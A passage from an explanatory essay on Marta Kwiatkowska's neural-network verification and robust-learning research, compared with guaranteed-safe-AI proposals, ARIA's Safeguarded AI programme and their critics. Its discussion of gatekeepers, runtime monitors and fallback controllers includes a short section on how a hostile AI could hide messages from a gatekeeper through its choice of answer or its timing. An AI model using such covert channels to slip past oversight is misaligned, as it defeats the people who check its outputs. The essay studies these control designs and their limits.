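The trade-off is a weaker kind of guarantee. The method samples altered images and weights at random, so "the worst quarter" means the worst quarter of random cases. An attacker who searches deliberately may find something worse. Estimating results further into the tail also takes more samples. For the digits network, an error of 0.1 at 95% confidence requires 2,520 samples for the plain average and 38,844 for the worst quarter.

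### Learning a robust network

When a network fails certification, the verifier returns a counterexample or a low bound but doesn't fix the network. Kwiatkowska and Zhang note that the developer may have to retrain at considerable expense, with no assurance that the new network will pass. They ask whether training could instead produce a network that is guaranteed to be robust.

Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, studied this question in a simplified setting, with Kwiatkowska as a co-author. An input is a string of *n* bits, and an unknown rule *c* gives each string the label 0 or 1. The learner knows which family the rule belongs to, sees labelled examples drawn from some distribution, and produces a guess *h*. An adversary may then flip up to ρ bits of a new input. The robust risk is:

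Prob(some *z* within ρ flips of *x* has *h*(*z*) ≠ *c*(*z*))

Efficient robust learning means making this risk small using a number of examples that grows only polynomially with *n* and with the accuracy and confidence required. The theorem is that, without assumptions about the distribution, this is possible only for trivial families. A family is trivial if, for each input length, it has at most two rules and they disagree on every input. The result holds even if the adversary can flip only one bit and the learner has unlimited computing time.

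A simple family shows why. Suppose the label copies either the first bit or the second, and the learner has to find out which. In the data these two bits are always equal, so every example fits both rules, and a learner that picks either one never makes a mistake on ordinary inputs. But the adversary can flip one of the two bits and present a string that begins 01. The first rule gives 0 and the second gives 1, so any guess is wrong under one of them. More examples don't help, because none begins with 01 or 10. For at least one of the two rules, the robust risk is at least one half.

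The theorem concerns the worst possible distribution, so robust learning may still work on real photographs, but any guarantee of it needs an assumption about the data. Gourdeau and colleagues study rules of the form "these particular bits are all 1". They assume that flipping one bit of an input never changes its probability by more than a constant factor, which is true, for instance, when all strings are equally likely. Under that assumption, efficient robust learning is possible if the number of flips allowed grows no faster than the logarithm of *n*. If it grows faster, robust learning from a polynomial number of examples is impossible even when all strings are equally likely.

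The threshold exists because random examples almost never satisfy a long rule. If a rule requires 40 bits to be 1, a random string satisfies it about once in a trillion times, so practically every example has the label 0 and the learner cannot tell one such rule from another. An adversary who can flip only a few bits rarely reaches a string that satisfies the rule, but one who can flip 20 often does, and the learner cannot determine the correct label for that string.

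They also show that robust learning can be computationally harder than ordinary learning. They take a problem that is hard to learn, encode its bits redundantly, and append the correct label as an extra bit. An ordinary learner can read the label from that bit, but an adversary may have flipped it, so a robust learner has to solve the original hard problem.

Gourdeau and colleagues suggest that requiring correctness in an entire neighbourhood may be "asking for too much", which is close to Kwiatkowska's complaint about verification. One solution is to let the learner request the label of any string it chooses, in addition to receiving random examples. It can then exactly identify a rule that requires certain bits to be 1 by starting from a string of ones and switching off one bit at a time. The thesis *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) continues this line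 of work, which by then included bounds for decision lists, a richer family of rules.

None of this work yet provides a way to train neural networks so that their robustness is guaranteed in advance. Existing training methods only make later certification more likely to succeed. *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports that such training produced the first useful robustness certificates for Bayesian neural networks. In 2025, Kwiatkowska still listed robust learning as a major challenge.

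### From one decision to a system

A car or a robot makes a sequence of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. In *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2023) bound the probability that a controller reaches a goal within a set number of steps without first entering an unsafe state. They have no equations for how the surroundings respond to each action, so they train a Bayesian neural network on recorded data to predict the response and use that network as the model in their proof.

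The calculation runs backwards from the goal. Suppose a robot can be at the goal, near it, far from it or in a hole, which is unsafe. With the controller fixed, the learned model gives these probabilities for one step:

- from near: goal 0.90, near 0.05, hole 0.05
- from far: near 0.80, far 0.10, hole 0.10

With one step left, the chance of success is 0.90 from near and 0 from far. With two steps left, it is 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.945 from near and 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 from far. With three steps left, it is 0.80 × 0.945 + 0.10 × 0.72 = 0.828 from far. Real positions are continuous, so Wicker and colleagues divide the space into cells and use a lower bound that is valid for every position in a cell, which gives a guaranteed minimum chance of success.

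The guarantee is about the learned model. If the floor is more slippery than the data suggested, and a step from near reaches the goal only 70% of the time, the true chance of getting from far to the goal in two steps is 0.56. As with the message protocol, the proof is still correct but no longer describes the real system. Here, the numbers in the model come from training rather than from an engineer. Wicker and colleagues state that their results hold for one specific distribution over the network's weights, and the proof does not establish that this distribution is right.

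The method draws new weights at every step, which treats uncertainty about the world as fresh noise. This modelling choice can greatly change the calculated probability. Suppose a robot has three attempts to push open a door and, given the data, it is equally likely that a push always works or that it never does. The true chance of success is 1/2, because if the first push fails, the others will too. Drawing a new possibility for each attempt instead gives 1 − (1/2)³ = 7/8.

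Wicker and colleagues also search for controllers with the highest guaranteed probability. On their hardest benchmark, this more than quadrupled the number of states they could certify and more than tripled the average guaranteed probability, compared with controllers that came from data alone. Some of the gain may come from behaviour that is easier to prove safe, so the new controllers aren't necessarily three times as safe. The method doesn't yet scale to the environments used in leading work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The world models in proposals for guaranteed safe AI raise the same question of accuracy on a far larger scale.

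Kwiatkowska's *neuro-symbolic games* address errors of perception, a different part of the problem. A neural network turns the continuous surroundings into a simple symbol, such as a cell on a grid, and an agent with a finite number of states acts on that symbol. A program can compute the network's preimages to divide the surroundings into regions that look the same to the agent, then work out a strategy that allows for the network's mistakes. In one example from the 2025 slides, a car uses a network trained on video to judge whether a pedestrian intends to cross. The analysis assumes a worst-case pedestrian who knows everything and tries to cause a crash. The proof now includes the perception network, but the modeller still supplies the rules for how cars and pedestrians move, and the examples are small.

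For larger systems, Kwiatkowska and Zhang suggest *assume-guarantee* reasoning, a standard idea in software verification. One could prove that a camera network locates objects to within half a metre, and separately that the controller is safe if its information is that accurate. Together the proofs would cover the whole system, and an engineer who replaced the camera network would only have to redo the first one. In 2023 they described this as a future direction, because the existing certification tools treated a network as a single block.

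### Verification as one part of safety assurance

Kwiatkowska ended both her 2023 Warsaw lecture and her 2025 Amsterdam lecture by saying, in almost the same words, that AI needs "integrated processes for validation and safety assurance, not just (probabilistic) verification". Validation means checking that the model and the specification fit the real situation, and the examples of the slippery floor and the negated film reviews cast doubt on that fit. She and Zhang also recommend certification mainly for safety-critical and security-critical uses, because it is resource-intensive, and suggest less demanding diagnostic methods elsewhere. In her abstract in PP-RAI's *Plenery speakers* (2025), she still describes adversarial examples as a reason to doubt that machine learning is ready for widespread deployment.

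In her Warsaw conclusions, Kwiatkowska returned to accountability, using the prediction of who will default on a loan as her example. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe proofs that a network gives similar people similar scores, and a lender could use such a proof. It would not show that the score predicts who will repay, or give a rejected applicant a reason for the decision. Both gaps are among the problems she said deployment raises.

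In the Amsterdam conclusions, Kwiatkowska put more weight on people. She expected that AI systems would probably need human involvement in decisions and would act as assistants, and she called for better support for the people who work with them. This is in tension with her warning about over-trust, since a person who relies too much on a system is a poor safeguard against the cases its certificate doesn't cover.

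## How her position compares with guaranteed safe AI

Since 2023, several researchers have proposed using proof to keep control of AI systems that may become more capable than people, a more ambitious goal than certifying a network's decisions. Kwiatkowska appears not to have commented publicly on these proposals, on a similar British government programme, or on the risk of an AI catastrophe. Any comparison therefore has to rest on what each side has written.

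According to TubeGraph's automatic summary of her 2025 interview, she regards large language models' apparent understanding as an illusion produced by statistics and interpolation, and expects human-like intelligence to take much longer than five or ten years. The summary also includes a remedy for invented answers, in which a language model conducts the conversation while a separate back end is responsible for the facts. The proposers want a similar structure, in which a capable but untrusted AI suggests actions and a trusted component decides whether to allow them.

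### The two proposals

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) defines guaranteed safe AI by three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a quantitative guarantee that the system, or each of its outputs, meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a bound on the probability of harm and need not be absolute. The paper's 17 authors include Clark Barrett, who helped develop the Reluplex verifier, and two Oxford researchers.

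The paper grades each component by how much safety it would provide. The last column of this table is an inference about where Kwiatkowska's work would fall:

| Component | Lowest level | Highest level | Kwiatkowska's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world | About 1 for surroundings learned by a Bayesian network; 3 or more for a heart model that physiologists can check |
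| Specification (0–7) | None | Everything people might want, in every context | 3: limited properties, written by hand |
| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | A sound bound, with a proof short enough for people to check | 9 for her sound bounds; lower for results from sampling |

Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above, and her methods reach that level for small systems. Her work is much further from the top of the other two scales, which rate the world model and the safety specification. An ordinary robustness proof has no world model, since it relates a network's inputs to its outputs and leaves out the effects of those outputs.

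In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro make the stronger claim that proof is the only path to controllable AI of human level or beyond. They want AI to write *proof-carrying code*, software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification, and they want powerful hardware to run only code of this kind. They argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem, and that checking a proof takes little computation even when finding it was hard. People would therefore not need to trust the AI that wrote the code.

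Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the deployed code will generally not be a neural network, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. They would use a trained network to discover an algorithm and then deploy something other than the network. Kwiatkowska takes the trained network as given and proves what she can about it.

### What the British programme now funds

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has run the Safeguarded AI programme since mid-2024. ARIA originally planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a *gatekeeper*, which blocks any action that lacks an acceptable proof.

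In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have paid a team to develop specialised AI for this workflow. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the necessary abilities would probably arrive anyway. The tools would now cover software and hardware verification as well as the control of physical systems.

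*Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the current director's statement of the programme's aims, reports that the £18 million intended for machine learning went to these open-source tools. Ammann gives a second reason for the change, which is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and ends in late 2027. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure. Such a firewall could stop an attacker who uses AI, but the verification would not cover the AI itself.

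A project that appears to belong to the ARIA programme uses PRISM, one of Kwiatkowska's own tools. According to the University of Oxford, Nobuko Yoshida and Kwiatkowska's long-standing co-author Dave Parker are using it to give quantitative guarantees for AI that automates business processes.

### Can anyone build a good enough world model?

The case for guaranteed safe AI depends on four premises: that people can build an adequate world model, that they can specify harm, that someone or something can find the proofs, and that the deployed system matches the one in the proof. Dickson (2024) argues against all four in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI, answers him and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

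Dickson's basic objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. His example is DNA synthesis, because Tegmark and Omohundro want synthesis machines that operate only with a proof of safety. He argues that predicting precisely whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes of simulated time for a single minimal cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

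Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be correct and sufficient for a safety proof. She wants models that are *sound overapproximations*, which include everything that could happen and possibly some things that could not. For viruses, she would check whether any viral protein could get the virus into a human cell, which means modelling a tiny patch of cell membrane instead of a body. The check would also reject some helpful gene therapies. In a comment under her post, Omohundro suggests a simpler approach, in which a biosafety board approves a list of sequences and the machine makes nothing else.

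These replies succeed by requiring less of the model. With an approved list, the board makes the biological judgments and the proof covers only the machine. That seems a sensible design, though it doesn't ensure that the board is right.

Most neural network verifiers also use overapproximation, and researchers in Kwiatkowska's field know that it loosens the bounds. A loose world model would likewise be sound, but it would forbid nearly everything. The disagreement is therefore about whether models of complicated systems can be both sound and tight enough to be useful. A comment apparently by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a software-testing specialist and critic of the agenda, dismisses the claim that they can as "risible". Ammann's example of a good enough abstraction, a table-tennis robot trained in simulation, has no certified error bound.

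Dalrymple and colleagues would build doubt about the model into the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for *n* steps should be safe in reality with probability at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With an ε of 0.001, this gives about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. To keep 99% over 1,000 steps, ε must be about 0.00001. Someone also has to justify the value of ε, which the proof cannot do. Kwiatkowska's reach-avoid guarantees for learned controllers have the same limitation because they depend on a distribution over models that the proof assumes.

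Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would show that accurate world models are possible. But its success would show at most that the AI has such a model, which people might be unable to inspect. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and interpretable, and suggest allowing for a set of possible behaviours instead, much as Kwiatkowska assumes the worst-case pedestrian in her example.

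### Can anyone specify harm?

Some safety requirements are easy to write down. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials, and they recommend starting with requirements like this before attempting "don't drive humanity extinct". They want people to remain responsible for specifications, with help from AI.

A chatbot that never gives harmful advice is a much harder case. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the world, and that people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable substitute for harm may work well until a capable system starts optimising for it. Dickson adds that a genuine photograph can mislead when shown out of context, so a ban on false statements would not prevent misinformation.

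Ammann concedes that the approach is unsuitable for chatbots because natural language is too open. She recommends it for areas that science understands well, such as electrical grids and supply chains. Hatfield-Dodds, who apparently wrote the comment, complains that advocates talk about closed domains when they argue that the approach is feasible, but about near-future AI in general when they argue that it is necessary. This is a fair objection to the claim that proof is the only path to control, but it matters less for ARIA's current programme, whose stated aims are more modest.

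Kwiatkowska's work on language supports Ammann's concession. Even for film reviews, she and La Malfa tested for semantic robustness rather than proving it. The prospects are better for cars and robots. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that an engineer can specify safety for a whole car without formally defining correct object detection. Kwiatkowska's neuro-symbolic games follow this approach. The goal is to avoid a crash, and the perception network is a component that may make mistakes.

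Even with a correct specification, a hostile AI could hide a message in its choice of answer if a task has many acceptable ones. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is unique as well as correct. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. One commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work this would cover, and another noted that the time an AI takes to answer could also carry information. Neither received a conclusive reply.

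### Can AI find the proofs?

This premise has gained the most support. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro relied on systems that could prove between half and four fifths of the theorems in a standard library. By the time of Ammann's reply to critics, AI systems' success rate on miniF2F, a benchmark of formally stated mathematics problems, had risen from 26% to 63% within a year. Programs such as Lean check every step of a formal proof mechanically, so people can accept a proof without trusting the AI that wrote it, as Tegmark and Omohundro's plan requires.

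But a benchmark states each problem precisely, whereas harm is hard to state precisely. Dickson granted in 2024 that AI was likely to help with proving, but he thought the main difficulty was modelling and specification, so better theorem provers don't answer his central objection. Ammann's 2026 thesis similarly argues that as AI takes over proof search, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Much of the ARIA money therefore goes to tools that help people write and audit specifications. AI may turn out to be good at this work too, for instance by generating cases that expose a gap in a specification, but success at theorem proving is weak evidence that it will.

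A better prover cannot prove a false statement. A stronger verifier would not have made the traffic-sign networks in the 2026 competition safer.

Large networks are another obstacle. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds calls model weights "completely intractable to reason about", and Ammann largely agrees. She answers that in guaranteed safe AI, the gatekeeper checks what the model proposes, and the proof concerns the proposal's effects in the world model rather than the large model's weights.

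This removes the need to verify a language model, but other neural networks would still need verifying. A gatekeeper for a car needs the positions of pedestrians, which today come from a neural network. Tegmark and Omohundro hope to work out what algorithms such networks have learned and rewrite them as ordinary code. Until someone can do that for perception, the gatekeeper will need evidence about the network's errors, and Kwiatkowska's methods could provide some of it. World models may also contain small neural networks, as Ammann notes, and existing verifiers work best on networks of that size.

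### Does the proof describe the machine in use?

Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to show that its landing software was free of certain internal faults. Dickson points out that the proof did not cover the physical landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributed only around 20% of the risk to software. He also asks how a buyer could know that a machine matches the one described in the proof, with no hidden backdoor or manufacturing defect. Users of a chatbot on a distant server cannot even inspect the machine.

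Ammann proposes tamper-resistant hardware and cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system. These could show that nobody had replaced the software, but people would also have to trust the hardware. To handle errors in the world model, she relies on monitoring during use. If observations depart from the model's predictions, a more cautious backup system takes over.

One design needs only short-term predictions. An advanced controller runs the system while the verifier checks, a couple of steps ahead, that a simpler controller could still bring it back to safety. If the simpler controller is about to lose that ability, it takes over. This is a good answer to Dickson's complaint that guarantees would hold only over short periods, provided that a safe fallback exists. Stopping is not always a safe fallback, as San Francisco's driverless taxis show.

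Kwiatkowska's group has built a related safeguard for a robot moving through a crowd. Her 2025 slides describe a program that predicts where pedestrians will walk, uses a statistical method to measure how uncertain those predictions are, and constructs a "shield" that restricts the robot's actions as it moves. The user can choose the probability threshold for the safety guarantee. In tests on real pedestrian data, the program outperformed earlier methods. This guarantee is statistical and depends on how well the program captures the errors in its predictions.

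The commenter, apparently Hatfield-Dodds, approves of monitoring but says it would be "entirely pointless" if there really were a guarantee. That is true of an unconditional guarantee. In Kwiatkowska's sense, a guarantee holds only if its assumptions do, so checking them during use is a natural part of safety assurance. Dalrymple and colleagues use the word in nearly the same way. Tegmark and Omohundro's language is less careful, and Dickson's criticism applies to them more than to the 2024 paper, which he wrongly reads as mostly promising zero failure rates.

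### Certifying frontier models directly

Other researchers still try to prove properties of language models themselves. In a June keynote at the programming-languages conference PLDI, *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems*, Singh (2026) described methods that certify properties such as secure code generation and the risk of catastrophic answers in conversation. According to the abstract, these methods give stronger guarantees than benchmarks or red teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. The abstract doesn't specify whether the guarantees are statistical or absolute.

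The related work includes both kinds. *formal guarantees*, notes on a talk about one group's research, describes confidence intervals computed from samples. For example, if 1,000 randomly chosen conversations contain no catastrophic answer, one can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 0.3%. This guarantee covers only the distribution from which the conversations were drawn, and an attacker doesn't choose prompts at random. A rate of 0.3% would also mean thousands of catastrophic answers in a few million conversations.

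The reading list for Singh's talk at the GSAI Seminar (2026) also includes a paper on a verifier, described in its title as deterministic. This is possible because a language model assigns an exact probability to each possible next word or word fragment. Suppose a program has checked some of the possible answers to one prompt, and the safe ones have a combined probability of 90% and the unsafe ones 4%. The probability of an unsafe answer is then certainly between 4% and 10%, because the remaining 6% is unchecked. This range has no sampling error, but it applies only to that prompt, and someone still has to define "unsafe" well enough for a program to recognise it.

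Kwiatkowska's work also has both kinds of guarantee, with bounds that hold with certainty for small Bayesian networks and sampled estimates for their worst cases. Singh extends certification to far larger models than hers, mostly by assessing how often a model misbehaves over a stated set of prompts instead of whether any input in a region can make it fail.

### Building safety in, and whose preferences count

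In her 2019 CONCUR paper, Kwiatkowska called for machine-learning components that are correct by construction, meaning that the process that produces them also ensures they meet their specification. She repeats the call in her 2025 slides, asking for "stronger methodologies beyond certification". Tegmark and Omohundro agree that it is often better to create a program and its proof together than to look for a proof afterwards. Doing this is harder for a component that learns from examples, as the theorems on robust learning by Gourdeau and colleagues show.

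Her group has also worked on how to obtain specifications. One paper in the slides describes a method for learning short logical rules, including probabilities, from examples of good and bad behaviour, which is meant to help people explain and debug a learned policy. An auditor could use such rules to see what a system had learned, though the rules would miss whatever the examples leave out.

Kwiatkowska's work comes closest to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, in a 2025 paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare or rate a model's answers, and training steers the model towards the answers they prefer. Kwiatkowska notes in her slides that when several people with different preferences give feedback, some may misreport their views to influence the result in their favour. Existing methods are not *strategyproof*, which means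 that people can gain by lying.

Suppose three people are asked how cautious an assistant should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and their true preferences are 3, 4 and 8. If the system takes the average, honest answers give 5, but the third person can raise the result to about 5.7 by saying 10. If the system takes the median, the result is 4 whether that person says 8 or 10, and an answer below 4 would only move it further from what they want. The other two can't gain by lying either.

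Feedback on a language model is much more complicated than a single number. According to the slides, the group found an algorithm that is approximately strategyproof and approaches the best policy as the numbers of people and samples grow. This result addresses a question that guaranteed safe AI leaves largely open. Dalrymple and colleagues say that society should ideally set the acceptable risks through collective deliberation, and ARIA's programme includes research on how to combine people's preferences fairly. A strategyproof method would make it harder for one group to manipulate that process, but it would not show that the preferences people honestly report are safe to act on.
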